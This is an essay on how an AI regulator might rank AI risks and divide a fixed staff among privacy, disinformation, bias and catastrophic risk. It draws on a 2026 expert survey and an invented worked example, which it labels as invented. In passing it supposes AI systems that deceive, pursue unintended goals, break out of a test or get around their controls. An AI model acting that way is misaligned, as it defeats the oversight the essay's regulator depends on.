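Starting in 2009, the Scottish Environmental Protection Agency tried to choose its priorities more deliberately. A group of senior staff picked about half a dozen projects. The next year they asked a wide range of managers for suggestions, to avoid favouring the "pet projects of the loudest shouters", then narrowed a top ten to six or seven. But they also spread the projects across departments so that no group would feel neglected, a reason unrelated to risk. Baldwin and Black don't think an agency can remove such influences, so they suggest that it say openly which priorities come from technical assessment and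 which from public concern.

### An expert ranking of AI risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues did for AI something like what the EPA's task force did for pollution. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds took place between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

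The experts considered 24 risks that earlier researchers had distilled from 74 lists. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies added no new safeguards, and then assuming that they added "pragmatic" and cost-effective ones. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

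| Risk | Average severity, 1–5 | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | Chance with pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| People using AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power and wealth | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
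| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The order means little, since only 0.05 points separate first from fifth. The ranking also depends on the question asked. Safeguards lowered the severity of every risk, but five still had a chance of catastrophe above 10%. These included environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%), but not competition or false information. When all the experts named their three greatest concerns, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 27%, and users' overreliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked twentieth for severity. Neither privacy nor discrimination reached the top five for severity or concern.

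Saeri and colleagues put ten kinds of harm, from deaths to lost privacy, on a single scale, which the EPA's task force had refused to do. They acknowledge that their levels may not match across kinds of harm. At $6 million a life, for example, a million deaths would be a loss of $6 trillion, sixty times the financial threshold for the same level. The meaning of "catastrophic" can also vary widely. An incident that killed 60 people would meet California's legal definition but reach only the middle level on their scale.

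The old complaint that categories overlap also applies to AI risks. The categories mix causes, such as competition between developers, with uses, such as cyberattacks, and results, such as false information. A model that helps someone make a bioweapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so a regulator with a separate team for each category would have two teams on one case.

### How far to trust the numbers

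The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody added safeguards. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these figures as if the risks were independent, because they are probably correlated. Doing so, with exactly a 10% chance for each, would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. Either the 18 risks overlap heavily or some of the estimates are too high.

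There are reasons to suspect the second. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. Each expert also rated the severity only of risks in their own field, which recalls Black's remark that every division of an agency calls its own work high risk. The concerns question partly corrects for this because it covered every risk.

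The experts disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes were, especially for dangerous capabilities, concentrated power and AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend. None of these has a history to estimate a rate from. The experts agreed much more about who is vulnerable and who is responsible. They judged users and the general public the most vulnerable, and assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and public authorities.

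### Comparisons with the public and with other hazards

Saeri and colleagues did not survey the public. A 2025 Pew Research Center study compared American adults with American AI experts, but it asked about concern rather than severity. It found that 56% of the public were very or extremely concerned that AI would lead to job losses, compared with 25% of the experts. For biased decisions, the figure was 55% in both groups. The mismatch the EPA found may therefore exist for some AI harms and not for others, and a regulator acting on bias would have as much support from the public as from experts.

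Other exercises rank AI against risks such as floods and pandemics, and its position depends on the period they cover. In the World Economic Forum's survey of more than 900 experts for its 2025 report on global risks, the harmful effects of AI ranked 31st of 33 over the next two years and sixth over the next ten. Misinformation, which AI makes easier to produce, was listed separately and ranked first over two years.

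Britain's 2023 National Risk Register, a guide for emergency planners, scored 89 hazards by the likelihood and impact of a bad but plausible scenario. These were acute events such as a pandemic or a cyberattack on infrastructure. The government did not score AI, which it treated as a chronic risk that develops over time. This suits planners, who need to know how many hospital beds a disaster would fill whether or not AI contributed to it. But a regulator learns little from the register about how much of the danger comes from AI or which developers to watch.

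None of these surveys or registers assigns staff or money to AI risks. The gap between Saeri and colleagues' two scenarios is the closest they come to estimating averted harm. It is largest for dangerous capabilities and competition between developers, at about ten percentage points each. But each expert could imagine different safeguards, and a risk that starts high has more room to fall. The study also did not cover the cost or effectiveness of safeguards, so the director of an AI office would still have to estimate both before reassigning investigators.

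## A worked example of dividing one hundred staff among four AI harms

This example shows how the director of an imaginary office might turn estimates of AI harms into numbers of investigators, and which of her assumptions matter most. She has 100 staff to divide among privacy, disinformation, bias and catastrophic risk, and she wants to avert as much harm as possible each year. All the inputs are invented round numbers, so the results are no guide to how many people a real office needs.

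| Harm (all figures invented) | Expected loss a year | Share the first ten staff avert | Harm the first ten staff avert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy breaches | $4 billion | 1% | $40 million |
| Disinformation | $6 billion | 0.5% | $30 million |
| Biased decisions | $2.5 billion | 2% | $50 million |
| Catastrophic risk | $1 billion | 2% | $20 million |

The catastrophe would kill 100,000 people and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. US agencies value a life at around $10 million in safety decisions (Jones, 2025, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*). At that value, the catastrophe would do $1 trillion of harm, so the expected loss is $1 billion a year.

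Each extra person averts less than the one before, because the first investigators take the best cases. In this example the first ten people on a harm avert the amount in the last column, the next 20 avert that much again, and so do the next 40. As a formula:

harm averted = A × log₂(1 + n/10)

Here n is the number of staff on the harm and A is the amount in the last column. With 30 people on bias, log₂(4) is 2, so they avert $100 million. Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* gives a reason to expect a curve of this shape. If a field contains many problems, some thousands of times harder than others, and the hard ones are no more valuable to solve, each doubling of effort brings roughly the same extra benefit. Privacy and bias cases probably fit this description. Cotton-Barratt warns that the pattern can break down when a field is new, as model testing is.

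### The last person on each harm

The director should keep moving people until the last person on each harm averts the same amount. If the last person on bias averted more than the last person on privacy, she could gain by moving someone from privacy to bias. The sum goes as follows:

1. With this curve, the last person on a harm averts about 1.44 × A ÷ (n + 10).
2. That amount is equal for all four harms only if n + 10 is proportional to A.
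3. The four values of n + 10 must add up to 140, which is the 100 staff plus ten for each harm.
4. The four values of A also add up to 140, in millions of dollars. So n + 10 is 40 for privacy, 30 for disinformation, 50 for bias and 20 for catastrophic risk.

Subtracting ten from each leaves 30 people on privacy, 20 on disinformation, 40 on bias and 10 on catastrophic risk. As a check, the thirtieth person on privacy averts $1.46 million in losses, about the same as the $1.48 million averted by the tenth on catastrophic risk. Together the staff avert $264 million in losses a year. Disinformation causes the largest loss but gets only 20 people, because this office can do little about it.

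The director can't approve every programme that is worth its cost. If a person costs $200,000 a year, a team of 100 would be worthwhile on any one of the four harms, since even the hundredth person on catastrophic risk would avert about $260,000 in harm. But staffing all four this way would take 400 people, and she has 100. Martin and Pindyck (2015) find a similar problem in *Averting catastrophes* for a society that faces several possible disasters. Averting all of them may not be worth the cost, even if averting each one alone would be.

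### Changing the chance of catastrophe

If the yearly chance of the disaster is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, the expected loss rises to $10 billion and A to $200 million, so the four values of A add up to $320 million. Catastrophic risk then gets (140 × 200 ÷ 320) − 10, or about 77 people. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, A is only $2 million and the same formula gives about minus eight people, so catastrophic risk gets none and the other three harms share all one hundred staff.

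| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Privacy | Disinformation | Bias | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 33 | 23 | 44 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30 | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 8 | 3 | 12 | 77 |

The office's effect on the risk matters just as much. If developers ignore what its testers find, the first ten testers might cut the risk by 0.02% instead of 2%. Even with a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe, A is then $2 million again and the best number of testers is zero. The table below shows how many people should work on catastrophic risk for each combination of probability and effect. Its middle column also applies to a director who thinks her first ten testers are equally likely to cut the risk by 2% or not at all.

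| Yearly chance of catastrophe | First ten testers cut the risk by 2% | By 1% | By 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 77 | 54 | 0 |

Jones found a similar pattern when he estimated how much of its national income a country should spend to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8% a year. But it was zero in a third of the simulations, essentially those in which the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

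Doubling any input would move a lot of staff. If privacy breaches did $8 billion of harm instead of $4 billion, privacy would gain 22 people, while doubling the chance of catastrophe would add 15 to catastrophic risk. But the inputs for catastrophic risk could be much more wrong. Breach reports and complaints might keep the privacy estimate within a factor of two or three of the truth. For catastrophic risk, Saeri and colleagues' experts gave 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, while the forecasting tournaments the paper cites gave between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Part of that gap arises because one tournament set the threshold at about 800 million deaths rather than a million. The size of the loss is also uncertain. If the director counted only a disaster that just reached the $1 billion in California's law, catastrophic risk would get no staff.

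A director who can't choose between estimates should average them instead of taking the middle one, 1 in 1,000. If she thinks 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 are equally likely, the average is about 1 in 200, and catastrophic risk should get 54 people. The high estimate dominates because underestimating the danger does more harm than overestimating it. An office that planned for 1 in 1,000 when the truth was 1 in 100 would avert $283 million less than it could have, while one that made the opposite mistake would avert $99 million less. Because one alarming forecast can move half the office to catastrophic risk, the director should check a forecaster's record before including the forecast in the average.

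### Adding real constraints

A real director couldn't reassign staff this freely. The table adds three cumulative constraints to the original example.

| Constraint added | Privacy | Disinformation | Bias | Catastrophic risk | Harm averted by the office |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 20 | 40 | 10 | $264 million |
| Complaints take 40 people | 40 | 17 | 35 | 8 | $261 million |
| A testing team needs at least 15 people | 40 | 14 | 31 | 15 | $259 million |
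| A national institute already does the work of 40 testers | 40 | 20 | 40 | 0 | $257 million |

The first constraint is a legal duty to handle complaints, which is hard to escape. Austria's data protection authority refused to act on a complaint from a man who had sent it 77 in about 20 months, and the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on his case in *Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde v F R* (2025). According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *A summary of 2025's key CJEU data protection judgments* (2026), the court held that the number of complaints doesn't justify a refusal on its own, and that an authority must also show that the person meant to abuse the system. EU law requires governments to give these authorities the staff they need, but that requirement alone doesn't enable a director to hire.

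If the duty puts 40 people on complaints, ten more than the best number, the office averts only $2 million less harm than it could, because the last few people assigned to each harm avert about the same amount. If complaints took 60 people, the office would avert $19 million less, and four people would be left for catastrophic risk.

Four people could not test a frontier model for biological, chemical and cyber dangers, and even eight might be too few. Bobtcheff, Gollier and Zeckhauser (2008), in *Resource allocation when projects have ranges of increasing returns*, study projects in which small efforts achieve almost nothing, larger ones achieve a great deal, and returns then diminish. They show that a small enough budget should all go to one project, because splitting it equally could leave every project too small to work. Suppose a testing team with fewer than 15 people prevents no harm.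 The director must then choose between 15 testers and none, and 15 is better by about $2.5 million. If the minimum were 20, it would be better to have no testers. Small changes in the inputs can therefore determine whether the team should exist at all, so it would be foolish to close one because of a result this close.

The office may also be unable to staff the team it wants, because few people who investigate complaints can test models. Suppose it has six testers and ten people leave the office each year. Even if it filled nine of those vacancies with testers, it would take a year to reach 15. Growing from 15 to 77 after a new estimate of the danger would take more than six years. The calculation is therefore more useful for planning hiring than for assigning current staff. The slow pace does let the director revise a bad estimate before she has acted on much of it.

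The best division of staff also depends on what other agencies do. If a national institute already does the work of 40 testers on the same models, the office's first tester is effectively the forty-first and averts about $570,000 of harm, much less than the last person on bias does. The office should then leave testing to the institute. But an institute that, like Britain's, can't compel developers to fix what it finds may avert less harm than its size suggests, and a few lawyers who can act on its findings might achieve more than extra testers. The director should also check that other agencies are still doing their share, because if one stopped taking bias cases, as the EEOC largely has for unintentional bias, this office would have more bias left to prevent.

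Finally, suppose AI agents break out of a test and the director assigns all one hundred staff to the incident for two months. The office would lose a sixth of the year's ordinary work, worth about $43 million. Moving only ten people for two months would cost less than $3 million. Those ten would presumably include everyone with relevant skills, while most of the other ninety would never have examined a model.

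### Four policies on the same numbers

The director can't use arithmetic to choose her goal. The law professor Cary Coglianese shows this in The Regulatory Review's *What Does Risk-Based Regulation Mean?* with the example of a regulator who can take only one of four options and knows all the figures with a high degree of certainty.

| Option | Probability of harm | Size of harm | Benefit of acting | Cost of acting | Net benefit |
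|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | $100 | $10 | $55 | −$45 |
| B | 0.3 | $80 | $24 | $40 | −$16 |
| C | 0.5 | $60 | $30 | $25 | $5 |
| D | 0.7 | $40 | $28 | $10 | $18 |

A regulator could pick A, C or D and call the choice risk-based. A is the biggest hazard, C is the biggest risk (probability times size), and working on D brings the greatest net benefit.

The director of the imaginary office faces the same choice of principle. The table below, which again leaves out the constraints, compares four policies, with two versions of "worst harm first". She plans for a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The last three columns show how much harm her office prevents, in millions of dollars a year, if the true chance is lower, the same or higher.

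| Policy | Privacy / disinformation / bias / catastrophic risk | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst first, by expected loss | 0 / 100 / 0 / 0 | 104 | 104 | 104 |
| Worst first, by size of disaster | 0 / 0 / 0 / 100 | 7 | 69 | 692 |
| Most harm averted | 30 / 20 / 40 / 10 | 246 | 264 | 444 |
| Equal shares | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 220 | 253 | 578 |
| Protected minimum plus a reserve | 35 / 16 / 34 / 15 | 238 | 261 | 499 |

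Worst first is easy to explain, but it leaves three harms with no staff and performs badly unless the chosen harm is both enormous and preventable. The rule also doesn't define "worst". Disinformation is worst by expected loss, but catastrophic risk is worst by the size of a single disaster.

Averting the most harm is by definition the best policy if the inputs are right. But it relies on a precise figure for the least certain input, and it would force a director who hears that the danger has fallen to disband her testing team. She also has only estimates to base the rule on, whereas US workplace inspectors could use measured effects.

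Equal shares avert only 4% less harm than the plan's best split if the plan's estimate is right, and much more if the danger is ten times greater. They need no estimates, and no team can complain of favouritism. However, the shares depend on how the office lists its harms. If it listed leaks of medical data separately from other privacy breaches, privacy would get 40 people instead of 25. An office with only 40 staff would have a worse problem, because each harm would get ten people, too few to test models.

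Under the last policy, the office keeps at least 15 people on each harm, divides another 30 by the rule of equal returns, and holds 10 in reserve. The reserve works on privacy complaints until an emergency. If the estimate is right, the policy averts $2 million less harm than the best split, or about 1% less. If the danger is greater, it does better than that split. The minimum stops the director from quietly running down a team in calm years, as the FSA did with its work on bank soundness. In an emergency she can move the reserve and anyone above the minimum, but she can't empty the other teams, as the FBI's managers came close to doing with small bank fraud.

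Keeping the reserve idle would cost nearly $15 million a year, so its members need work they can drop for two months without harming anyone. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) offers a way to decide when to call them out. It sorts AI risks by urgency and possible consequences, and recommends a rapid response, long-term monitoring, safeguards before release or routine management. Urgency depends on whether harm is already occurring, how fast it spreads and how long the chance to intervene will last. A large harm that builds up slowly could therefore not require the reserve.

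A team with a guaranteed minimum of 15 staff has little reason to give any up, even if the harm it works on has shrunk or another agency has taken over the work. The office should therefore review each minimum every few years and publish its reasons for keeping it.

Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, gives a more formal reason to split staff when nobody knows what works. His method minimises regret, the gap between what a policy achieves and what the best policy would have achieved. Suppose ten people could each avert $1.5 million on complaints, while on model testing each might avert anything from nothing to $3 million. The share that should go to testing is:

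(best case for testing − known value of complaints) ÷ (best case − worst case) = (3 − 1.5) ÷ (3 − 0) = one half

If testing turns out to be worthless, the five testers could have averted $7.5 million in harm by working on complaints. If testing turns out to avert $3 million a person, the five people on complaints could have averted $7.5 million more by testing. No other split has a smaller worst-case loss. But the method gives a lot of power to whoever sets the best-case estimate. If a testing team persuaded the director that each tester might avert $15 million, it would get nine of the ten people.

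Manski adds that splitting staff lets an agency learn which option works and then shift people towards it. The office could learn this way about complaints and bias cases, but hardly at all about catastrophes, which are too rare.

### Objections and replies

Critics can say that nobody knows the probability of an unprecedented disaster, so the calculation rests on a guess. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, reply that it is often enough to know that a risk exceeds some low value. In the example, a 15-person testing team is worth having if the yearly chance of catastrophe is above about 1 in 1,250. For comparison, they cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% existential risk from AI over a century, which is roughly 1 in 950 a year if spread evenly. That estimate is one person's judgement, and it concerns a much worse disaster than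 the one in the example. The reply works for deciding whether to have a team, but less well for deciding how big it should be, since the answer ranges from 15 to 77 people.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's view that where nobody can put a probability on a catastrophe, "a large margin of safety makes a great deal of sense". He would still have regulators choose the cheapest way to achieve their aims. A government can build such a margin into the rules it writes for developers, who bear most of the cost. An office with a fixed staff can't add a margin as easily, because any extra staff it assigns to catastrophic risk must come from its work on privacy and bias.

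Others object to valuing harms in dollars, much as the EPA's task force refused to combine its four lists. But as Esty replied to the EPA's critics, officials make such comparisons anyway, and this director makes them whenever she assigns staff. On the curves in this example, equal shares are best only if ten people's work on bias is worth as much as ten people's work on catastrophic risk. She can work out what her staffing implies and ask whether she believes it. She has to choose the weights herself, but she can change them openly and see how much the allocation depends on them. If she counted every dollar of harm from bias twice, because it falls on people who are already disadvantaged, bias would go from 40 people to 64.

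The objection about fairness is harder to answer. A woman whom a biased tool has just rejected has definitely been harmed, and it may seem wrong to tell her that the investigator is busy with a disaster that will probably never happen. Coglianese's example avoids this problem by assuming that the benefits and costs of every option fall on the same people. Shulman and Thornley reply that the victims of a disaster would also be people alive today. They put the average American's chance of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster within the next decade at about 1%, and they argue for prevention without counting future generations. That answers the objection that catastrophe work neglects living people, but it doesn't settle whether a certain injury to one person should outweigh a small chance of death for many. A protected minimum is a reasonable compromise, because it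 guarantees some help to people harmed now without letting their claims block all other work.

People with similar complaints may get different treatment if the office has time for only some of them. Manski notes that societies already accept such differences in random tax audits and jury service, where everyone has the same chance of selection. A lottery among equally serious complaints would be fair in the same way, though that would be little comfort to someone whose complaint wasn't chosen.

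### Work that serves several harms

So far, each person in the example has worked on one harm, which makes the conflict look worse than it is. Saeri and colleagues point out that a single model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons, so a safeguard built into the model can reduce many harms at once. Their examples are filters on users' requests and the model's answers, and better protection against theft of the model. An inspector who makes a developer repair a faulty filter might therefore stop the model from both producing fake intimate images and helping someone with a pathogen.

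In the example, the last person assigned to each harm averts about the same amount. So if someone's work does 40% as much on each of the four harms as a specialist's would, that person averts about 1.6 times as much as one more specialist (4 × 40%). Shared work is better than adding a specialist whenever it does more than 25% as much on each harm.

Shared work is also a good choice whether the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100. At 1 in 10,000, work on catastrophic risk is worth very little, but shared work's 40% on each of the other three harms still adds up to 120%. The director can therefore build a shared team first, while experts argue about the probability.

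Incident reporting is the most obvious work to share. A developer could use one form to report whether personal data leaked, whether the system treated any group worse, whether it produced false claims or fake images, and whether it got around its controls. One analyst could read the reports and send each case to the right specialist. Model testing can be shared too, because the office has to negotiate access, run the model and record its answers only once, whether the questions concern nerve agents or job applicants' names. The office still needs separate specialists to judge the answers, because someone who can check the chemistry usually can't judge whether a hiring tool is fair.

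Bias investigators would still need employers' own records, and the shared team would need a written rule fixing the share of its time for each harm. Otherwise the team could end up working only on escapes, because a developer's report of an escaped agent will seem more pressing than its report that a system gives women lower scores.
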